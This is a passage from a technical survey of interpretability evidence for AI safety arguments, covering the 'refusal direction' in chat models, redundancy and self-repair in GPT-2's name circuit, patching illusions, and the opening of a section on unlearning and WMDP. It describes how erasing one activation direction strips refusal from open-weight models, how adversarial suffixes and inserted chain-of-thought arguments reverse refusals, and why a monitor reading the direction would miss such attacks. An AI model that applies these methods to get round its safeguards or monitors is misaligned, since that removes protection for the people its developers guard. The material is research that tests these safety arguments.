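|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do what the harm requires | The missing capability is necessary for the harm, by every route | A complete list of routes, and failure despite strong elicitation at tasks that any dangerous model could do |
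| Safeguard: a protection stops the harm | The protection is sufficient to prevent the harm, for stated users and attacks | Attacks on the whole system by people as skilled and persistent as those users, and reasons to think that nobody outside the range has access |
| Detection: a monitor would reveal the harm in time | The signal is necessary for the harm | The share of harmful cases that show the signal, including cases in which somebody tries to hide it |
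| Testing: the model passed | Passing is sufficient evidence of safety | Results of the same test on models known to be unsafe |
| Credit: a training step made the model safe | The step was necessary for the model's safety | The same training without the step |

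## A single direction said to be necessary and sufficient for refusal

Several of these arguments could use the refusal direction, since a developer might strengthen it as a safeguard or monitor it as a warning signal. Arditi and colleagues claimed, based on two experiments, that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Other researchers have since tried variations of both experiments.

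### The two experiments

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. All were chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, and none wrote out reasoning before answering.

To test necessity, the researchers erased the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud, hacking and disinformation. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far fewer and gave harmful answers. To test sufficiency, the researchers added the direction while each model responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

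In a smaller trial on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the researchers used token probabilities instead of counting refusals. For each model, they took the probability p that an answer would open with a token typical of that model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and averaged its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), over the prompts. When they erased the direction, the average on harmful prompts was −4.2 or lower in every model, which corresponds to a p of at most 1.4%. When they added it, the average on harmless prompts ranged from 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, a p above 99.9%, down to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, a p of about 53%. On this measure, the evidence for necessity is strong in all 13 models, but the direction was only just sufficient in Llama-3 70B.

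In the main experiments, an answer counted as a refusal if it contained one of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A second model judged whether the answer was harmful, since an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Asked to prove that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with its refusal direction erased said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Gemma 7B described a "bomb" made of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are bath bomb ingredients. Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal but then gave a harmful outline. So even a perfect result on refusal would not establish how harmful the answers were.

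Erasing a direction can also stop a behaviour by damaging the model in general. Arditi and colleagues checked for this with standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and scores fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, on which every model did worse. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model that has stopped refusing might well answer differently. General damage therefore probably does not explain the lost refusals.

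### Choosing the direction

The researchers had many directions to choose from. For each layer, and for each token between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. The researchers tried out the candidates on the 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts of the smaller trial, and kept the one whose removal did most to reduce refusal. To qualify, a candidate also had to meet three conditions:

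- Adding it to harmless prompts made a refusal more likely than not.
- Erasing it on harmless prompts barely changed the model's predictions.
- It did not come from the last fifth of the layers.

The last condition guards against directions that seem important only because they come late in the model. A direction near the output might just represent the word "I". Erasing it would stop the model from writing "I cannot" without affecting any decision to refuse.

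Candidates therefore had to be sufficient to be considered, and the one that looked most necessary was chosen. The main result is still not circular, because the main experiments used 200 new prompts, and a direction that happened to suit only the selection prompts would have failed on them. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an "existence proof". In each of the 13 models, they found at least one direction that could induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed. This does not show that the other candidates could not do the same.

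They also don't establish what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", and erasing it would then stop the model from detecting a reason to refuse but leave its ability to refuse intact.

Arditi and colleagues added the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts at that layer, so a harmless prompt's activations ended up roughly where a harmful prompt's would normally be. This makes the result less open to the objection that a large enough push can produce almost any behavior. A stronger objection is that they erased the direction at every layer but added it at only one, which raises the question of what erasing it at only one layer would do.

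### Erasing the direction under other conditions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, erased a refusal direction from the activations at a single layer of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. The 33 new refusals violate the "no prevention" assumption behind Tian and Pearl's formula, which would give a negative probability of necessity with these totals. At the level of individual requests, the direction at that layer was necessary for 17 of the 62 original refusals, or 27%. Even that is an overestimate, because all 17 new answers began by agreeing and then steered the user elsewhere.

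A different form of removal changed what one layer's components could write into the activations. On the same requests, with a slightly different set-up, it cut refusals from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on questions of moral judgment fell from 75% to 60%. Erasing random directions left that accuracy at about 75%, so some of what the edit removed was not specific to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson changed one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues changed all of them, which may account for some of the remaining refusals.

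The instructions that come with a request matter as well. A system prompt is a text that a developer places before the conversation, and the standard one for Llama-2 tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues measured how many of 159 harmful requests their models answered once the direction was gone, with and without the standard system prompt:

| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
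|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B hardly needed the direction to refuse. In Mackie's formula, (A and X) or Y, the system prompt was a Y for the Llama-2 models, another way to produce a refusal. Qwen's own system prompt doesn't mention safety, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between the model families, because giving Llama-2's prompt to two of the Qwen models had little effect. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general. A claim that the direction is necessary for refusal in Llama-2 therefore has to specify the system prompt.

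### Refusals of other kinds

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model to draw a picture, request a summary without including the document, or ask what the model had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted such cases into 11 kinds. For each kind, they computed a direction in Qwen-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

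The directions differed, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma, most pairs had cosines of about 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.96 or more.

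Joad and colleagues then erased one direction at a time and counted how many refusals, of all 11 kinds together, turned into answers. The results depended heavily on which prompts had gone into the direction:

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts, selected by what the model itself refused | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Safety prompts, selected by the dataset's labels | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
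| All 11 kinds, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions that drew a crisp refusal, average of five samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

The main text of the paper reports 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for a direction drawn from all 11 kinds, and concludes that different refusals share a common core. In the appendix's detailed results, however, the 87.1% is for a direction drawn from safety prompts selected by label, and the 69.5% and 81.1% are the best results from the five samples of short questions. The averages for the direction that mixed all 11 kinds are about half as high. The Llama figures also need some caution, because the test prompts for that model were ones that a Qwen model had refused.

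In the top two rows of the table, both directions came from the same dataset, the same number of prompts and the same subtraction of averages, yet erasing one stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and erasing the other stopped 75.8%. Anyone who tried only the first would have concluded that Gemma's refusals do not depend on a single direction. A low figure after ablation may mean only that the experimenter estimated the direction poorly. It can also mean that another mechanism caused the refusals instead, and Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. The low figures therefore do not refute Arditi and colleagues, who searched for a direction that worked, but they do show that the usual method of finding a refusal direction can produce one that is almost irrelevant to whether the model refuses.

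The best directions control some kinds of refusal more than others. In Gemma, erasing the direction in the second row stopped 95.7% of refusals about content, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice, but only 25% of refusals of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The gap in Qwen was smaller, at 92.4% and 75.7%. So "necessary for refusal" is too broad for Gemma, and "necessary for most refusals of harmful or improper content" would be closer.

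### Models that reason before they answer

A model that answers immediately has to determine by the first word whether to refuse, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first and can determine this at any point in it. Most of the evidence so far comes from models that answer immediately, while reasoning models have become the usual design for strong systems.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models: two smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had each model write five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. Fixing the chain made refusals much more predictable in all four models, and almost fully predictable in GPT-OSS-20B. This means the prompt alone did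 not determine whether a model refused, because if it had, answers from different chains would have varied no more than answers from the same chain.

For some prompts, a single sentence in the chain of thought was enough to change whether a model complied. One DeepSeek model's answers scored 0.98 for compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its chain of thought began with a statement that the model was trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft. The score was 0 when the chain began with a statement that someone was asking the model how to commit identity theft, although both openings describe the same request. The openings had similar effects on the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same teacher. GPT-OSS-20B tended to reach its decision more gradually over the whole chain.

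Yamaguchi and colleagues also erased refusal directions from the four models, computing one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. Harmful answers became more common in every model, but less reliably than in models that do not reason, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically dropped by 5% to 30%. This drop makes it harder to establish that the directions are necessary for refusal, because general damage to the models may partly explain the increase in harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues could largely rule out that explanation in their own experiments.

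Text in the chain of thought can also reverse a refusal without anyone editing an activation. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. An argument that the request was dangerous made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and an argument that the request was legitimate made it answer six of ten requests it had refused (five when the test was repeated). Activations moved along the refusal direction as the arguments for answering grew stronger. But about one in five random directions showed a movement at least as large, so the experiment does not show that the arguments worked through the refusal direction. It also used too few prompts to estimate how often such arguments succeed.

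### Many directions are enough

The case for sufficiency has held up better, but it has become less informative because steering along almost any of the directions tested makes a model refuse most prompts. Joad and colleagues steered their three models along each of the 11 directions, using 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Before steering, the model had refused half of each type. Afterwards, in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, it refused at least 88% of the harmful prompts and at least 85% of the benign ones. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's rate of refusing harmful prompts at 50% and raised Llama's only to 65%.

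These tests fill a gap in the original design, which added the direction only to harmless prompts. The model had answered half of the harmful prompts used here, and in Gemma seven of the 11 directions made it refuse every harmful prompt. Steering can therefore cause a refusal even when the model has processed a harmful request and would otherwise have complied.

Yet if steering along almost any of 11 directions produces refusals, the success of one direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses it to refuse. The directions did affect the style of the refusals. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while steering along the directions from safety prompts made it mention harm and illegality.

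Overlap between the directions might explain why so many of them work. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, pushing an activation 100 units along one also moves it 50 units along the other, and we can't tell from a steering test which movement mattered. But overlap with the general safety direction seems to explain only part of the result. In Gemma, the direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of 0.127 with the safety direction, so 100 units along it amount to about 13 units along the safety direction. Gemma refused 25% of benign prompts when pushed 10 units along the safety direction and 59% when pushed 30 units. It refused about 90% when pushed 100 units along the incomplete-request direction, so most of that effect must have had another cause.

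To find what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts. At each of the three layers examined in Gemma, any two kinds of refusal shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features. They conclude that the 11 directions combine mostly the same features in different proportions, and that steering along any of them strengthens much the same set.

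Other work suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports several independent directions that each mediate refusal, as well as whole cones of directions that do. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) repeats that paper's caution that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Changing one may still alter the effect of the other, so only an intervention can settle whether they are independent.

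Khindkar and Povarova attempted such an intervention in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". At first, the model refused or deflected every prompt of both kinds. Switching off 250 features associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two functions have partly separate bases.

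However, the evidence is stronger for harmful requests than for questions about the model. The first figure reflects a real change, since the answers to harmful requests became measurably more compliant. The 35% figure comes from a program that looks for typical wording, and a language model's ratings of the same answers show mostly a change in how the model declined. Outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% that were neither. The experiment also used only 10 to 20 prompts of each type. It supports separate control over refusing harmful requests, but on questions about the model it mainly shows that the features affect how the model declines.

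Their test of sufficiency gave a weaker result than Joad and colleagues obtained. Setting the same features to their usual levels for harmful requests made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 benign questions, and doing the same with the features for questions about the model made it refuse 7. Random features produced no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect was specific to the chosen features, but even the features for harmful requests were sufficient in only 16% of cases. The likely reason for the difference is that 250 features capture only part of what a direction through the whole activation does. The size of the intervention probably does not explain it, because Khindkar and Povarova measured a natural gap of about 146 units between harmful and ordinary prompts at the layer where Joad and colleagues had added 100.

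### What a safety argument can take from this

Refusal is fragile in these models if an attacker who has the weights can find one edit that stops refusals of harmful requests without ruining the model. It doesn't matter whether other directions would also have worked, or whether the model still declines incomplete requests. Llama-2's system prompt gives it some protection, but someone running the model privately can leave the prompt out. Arditi and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that refusal training is not a sufficient safeguard for the published weights of the models they tested. The conclusion is somewhat weaker for Llama-3.1 and the reasoning models, because erasing a direction left more refusals in place or made the model less capable. Reblitz-Richardson offers a reason for the fragility. In OLMo-3, about three-quarters of what influences the refusal decision lies outside the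 part of the activations that carries moral content, and the model distinguishes right from wrong about as well after it stops refusing as before.

An emergency switch that forces a model to refuse needs only a sufficient direction. Given the results on 11 directions, the developer can use whichever one works and does not have to find the model's own mechanism. However, the model will then refuse nearly everyone. A smaller push might leave it more useful. At 10 units, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of benign ones, depending on the direction.

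To detect harmful requests by watching the direction, a developer would need them to register on it every time, including when the model is about to comply. Neither of the original experiments tested this, and another result in the same paper counts against it. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and added an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The requests then registered on the direction about as weakly as harmless ones did. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. A monitor that read the refusal direction would have missed these requests for the same reason that the model failed to refuse them. This was one suffix on one small model, but a developer would want a monitor to catch this kind of case. A signal tied to the harmfulness of the request might do better. Arditi and colleagues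 note that Zou and colleagues studied such a direction and found that suffixes hardly changed it.

Protecting the direction, for example by training a model so that nobody can easily erase or suppress it, would secure refusal only if an intact direction were enough to make the model refuse whatever else an attacker changed. The steering results make this plausible when the direction is added strongly, but they don't show that the model would still refuse with the direction at its ordinary strength and a misleading chain of thought. Researchers could test this by holding the direction at the level it normally reaches on harmful requests, letting skilled attackers try everything else, and counting how often the model still refuses.

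## Removed components whose work other components take over

A part of a model may be doing work even if removing it changes nothing. In the "A or B" circuit, for example, B keeps the output on when A is removed. An ablation that stops a behaviour can also mislead, because it may have removed one of many steps that produce the behaviour, or something the model needs for almost every task. A developer who deletes a component to remove a dangerous ability is relying on the component being necessary for that ability. The best-studied example involves a harmless sentence about two people in a shop.

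### How GPT-2 picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here, the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer also has an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately.

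A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted John's logit from Mary's, and the average difference was 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the task in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
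2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this record and direct attention away from John.
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

If this account is right, repeating Mary's name as well should cause the model to make more errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 rated John as more likely than Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. This result supports the account without any ablation.

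The name movers write the answer, but they are not necessary for it, even as a group. When the researchers knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a direct effect on the output, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these had already closely resembled name movers before the knockout, while others had behaved differently, for example by attending to both names equally.

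The MLPs illustrate both mistakes. Knocking out any single MLP after the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all of them together made the task impossible. So a component can seem unnecessary when removed alone and still belong to a group the model needs. The task does require the first MLP, but this does not show that the first MLP chooses between the names.

### Three tests of a circuit

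Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the heads in a set K. They ran C alone by knocking out every head outside it.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient by requiring a small gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, between the model's score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score. A simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others had a gap of only 0.1. A test of sufficiency therefore gives no reason to include the backup heads, even though they can take over the name movers' work when the name movers are removed.

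Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. This covers necessity because K can be the whole circuit, in which case the test compares an empty circuit with the parts of the model outside C. If those parts can still complete the sentence, the circuit was not necessary. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a deliberate search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient, but the evidence does not show that it is complete.

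Minimality requires that for each head v in the circuit C, there is some set K of other heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Head v therefore only has to make a difference once the heads in K are removed. This is weaker than ordinary necessity and close to Mackie's INUS condition, a necessary part of a sufficient set. A backup head could pass with the name movers as K, even if removing it from the intact model had no effect. All the heads passed, although the least important accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

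### Self-repair in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation.

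The prompts called for facts, such as the sport a named person plays. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the leading answer. Late MLPs normally lower that answer's score, but they lowered it less once the layer promoting the answer was gone. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

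A small ablation effect therefore has at least two explanations besides irrelevance, and McGrath and colleagues illustrate both with toy models. In one, a second part supplies the missing value. In the other, a later part always cancels the first part's contribution, so removing the first part leaves the output unchanged. They warn against taking a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant. It remained unclear why training produces self-repair, since models in ordinary use always run with all their layers.

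### Whether the repair is real

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most observed "self-repair" comes from parts of a model that oppose others all the time, rather than from parts that switch on in response to damage. When an experimenter removes a signal, the opposition to it shrinks, so the model does better than expected, as if another part had taken over. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied fit this description, since they were already lowering the leading answer's score before the ablation.

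A single deletion cannot distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set the core to a series of values, which they call doses and write as λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much a later part r contributed to the correct verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

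E(λ) = own + γλ

*own* is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the slope. As the core's signal weakens, a part with a negative slope, called a "counterweight", contributes steadily more, while a part that switched on only when the core failed would contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more.

One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. In the normal model it contributes −0.79, which counts against the correct verdict. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) raises its contribution to −0.39. An experimenter might call this gain of 0.40 repair, but the neuron still counts against the correct verdict, only less strongly.

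Of the 81 later parts tested in the four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were "relays", whose contributions fall along with the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict a slope's size from the model's weights before running any ablation.

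They then changed the values of two of the three name movers in the GPT-2 circuit. Seven of the ten later heads followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

These results are good evidence that some apparent self-repair is a reduction in opposition from other components, but weaker evidence that this explains the backup name movers. The steepest slope in GPT-2, −0.89, belongs to a head that normally lowers the score of the name it attends to. The steepest slope among the backups is −0.13, and two of the seven backups tested had slopes that could be zero. The experiment also left the third name mover in place, so it did not repeat the knockout that first revealed the backups. The straight line is an approximation, since a slightly curved one predicted the intermediate doses better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a part that has almost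 no effect in the normal model but switches on under ablation.

The dispute hardly affects claims of necessity. If the model still gives the right answer after a part is removed, that part was not necessary for the answer, whether another part became active or an opposing part became weaker. The dispute does affect whether researchers can find the compensating parts in advance. An opposing part is already active in the normal model, while a truly dormant backup might not show up until another part is removed.

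### Refusal without the refusal heads

Refusal shows similar redundancy. In early work on Llama-2-7B, researchers found a set of attention heads that could make the model refuse. But when they ablated these heads on a harmful prompt, or replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, the model still refused strongly. The heads seemed sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

Subtracting the average refusal signal that these heads produced did stop refusals. Other parts of the model probably write much the same signal, so deleting these heads leaves plenty of it behind. This would also explain how erasing the refusal direction at every layer can stop refusals when no particular group of heads is necessary. Anyone who claims that something is necessary for refusal has to specify whether they mean the signal or the parts that produce it.

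Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundancy at a finer level in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and identified sets of features whose removal stopped refusals. Many of these features were inactive on the prompts. Llama answered about 70% of 861 harmful prompts when the researchers removed the full set, but 43% when they removed just the active features. In Gemma, the share fell from about 33% to 12%. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect on refusals in either model. Some inactive features probably become active when others are removed and help restore the refusal. In Llama, about three-quarters of the inactive features studied did become active.

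This looks like the switching on that Ahmad and colleagues could not rule out, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because a sparse autoencoder outputs zero for a feature whose signal is too weak, and so a gradual change can look like a switch. In Llama, nearly all the newly active features were also active on the marker at the start of the text, and many seemed to concern punctuation or code, so their role in refusal is hard to interpret. In Gemma, however, strengthening such features made the model refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of meditation.

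### Replacement values that the model never produces

Backups make an ablation's effect too small, and an unnatural replacement value can make it too large. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results. To avoid unnatural values, they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that the head was passing on a name.

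Ahmad and colleagues' scale can express how far a replacement goes. If m is the midpoint between the part's values on the two prompts of a pair, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In the earlier example, the direction has a value of 3 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, so m is 2.5 and Δ is −1 on a harmful prompt. Setting the direction to zero gives a dose of −5, which is far beyond the dose of 0 from removing only the difference between the prompts or the dose of −1 from replacing the harmful value with the harmless one.

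Substituting an average is safer but not always safe. For one of the GPT-2 name movers, it took 8% of the prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to 1, and for another, 40%. Copying a value from a randomly chosen prompt hardly changes the value if the other prompt is of the same kind, so the ablation removes almost nothing. If the other prompt is of the opposite kind, the signal reverses. An ablation can therefore have a small effect without any backup, because the replacement was too similar to the original.

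### Activating a dormant pathway

Researchers can also replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can create a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, but if it had any other value, the network would add twice that value to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. The units hold (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5.

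The next patch uses the direction that mixes the first two units equally, and copies its value from the second run into the first. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works as well as copying the third unit, which is the one that carries the number. It works because it uses information in the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which can affect the output but normally carries no information.

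Erasing the mixed direction on an input of 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, so ablation does not expose the problem. An experimenter who ran only these two tests would call the direction necessary and sufficient for the output, although the network normally relies on the third unit. Copying the first two units in full reveals the error, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

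Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2's name task. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether Mary or John came first, and searched one MLP for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP, which includes the direction, increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the MLP's output, patching the rest reduced the difference by only 13.5%. They called the direction's apparent role an "interpretability illusion".

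Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the last of these checks to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Because the second and third units can cancel each other out, part of the third unit's direction also counts as having no effect on the output. Discarding that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. A direction that Makelov and colleagues accept therefore fails the check. Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

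Makelov and colleagues used the average logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half the difference matters even if it seldom changes the answer by itself. They also conceded that the labels in the toy network are partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues are right that discarding the ineffective part is not a reliable test by itself, but their objection does not affect the evidence from patching the whole MLP. If the MLP were an important source of information about name order, replacing all of its activations should have moved the model toward the wrong name, and it did not. Patching the direction can change the answer, but that is poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

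The problem is less likely to affect the refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues worked with the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its result. Makelov and colleagues consider patches there less prone to the illusion. In the same GPT-2 task, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the equivalent ineffective part.

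### Removing parts together

Researchers have to remove components both individually and together to distinguish an idle component from one with a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on the GPT-2 name circuit. Removing the three name-mover heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. If the heads had worked independently, this ratio would have been about 1.

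Gong and colleagues also searched for backups without using the known list. For each remaining head, they measured the effect of removing it, first from the intact model and then from the model without its name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect had grown. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best method that examined only the intact model, it did so 67% of the time. They prove that examining only the intact model can fail completely, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have identical measurements until something else is removed.

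Removing any three heads might have activated the same backups, so the researchers needed controls. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets identified the backups no better than chance. In another test, the researchers removed the name movers but held the heads found by their search at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, so the change in those heads had been keeping the answer correct. The same result could occur if those heads normally worked against the correct answer and did so less after the removal. This test therefore does not settle the dispute with Ahmad and colleagues, which requires testing at several doses.

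Together, these experiments suggest what to try after a single ablation:

| Possible explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The part is idle | Remove it jointly with other parts | It adds no damage in any combination tried |
| The part has a backup | Remove both, singly and jointly | Joint removal does more damage than the separate effects added together |
| An opposing part eased off | Vary the removed signal in steps | The other part's contribution changes steadily, starting from the normal model |
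| The replacement value did the damage | Use zero, an average and values from other prompts | The effect largely disappears with values the model normally produces |
| Any similar damage would do the same | Remove random parts, matched for size and disturbance | The random removals have a similar effect |

Joint removal soon requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this computation by testing each head against one starting set, but someone has to choose that set. If the backups have backups of their own, finding them takes another round of testing.

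## Unlearning and whether the knowledge is gone

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Developers would like to claim that the knowledge is gone, which would support an inability argument because nobody could extract it by tricking or retraining the model. If the model still has the knowledge but doesn't show it, unlearning is a safeguard, and the developer has to argue that it will withstand attacks.

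The usual evidence that unlearning has removed knowledge from a model is a low score on questions about the unlearned subject. A low score is necessary, since a model that scores higher than guessing and general knowledge would allow must still contain some of that knowledge. It is not sufficient, because the model may retain a fact that doesn't affect its answers to those questions.

### One method, step by step

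Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a strong form of the claim in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wrote that even if someone tricks an unlearned model into ignoring its safety training, the model will "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users".

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was originally a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,700. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

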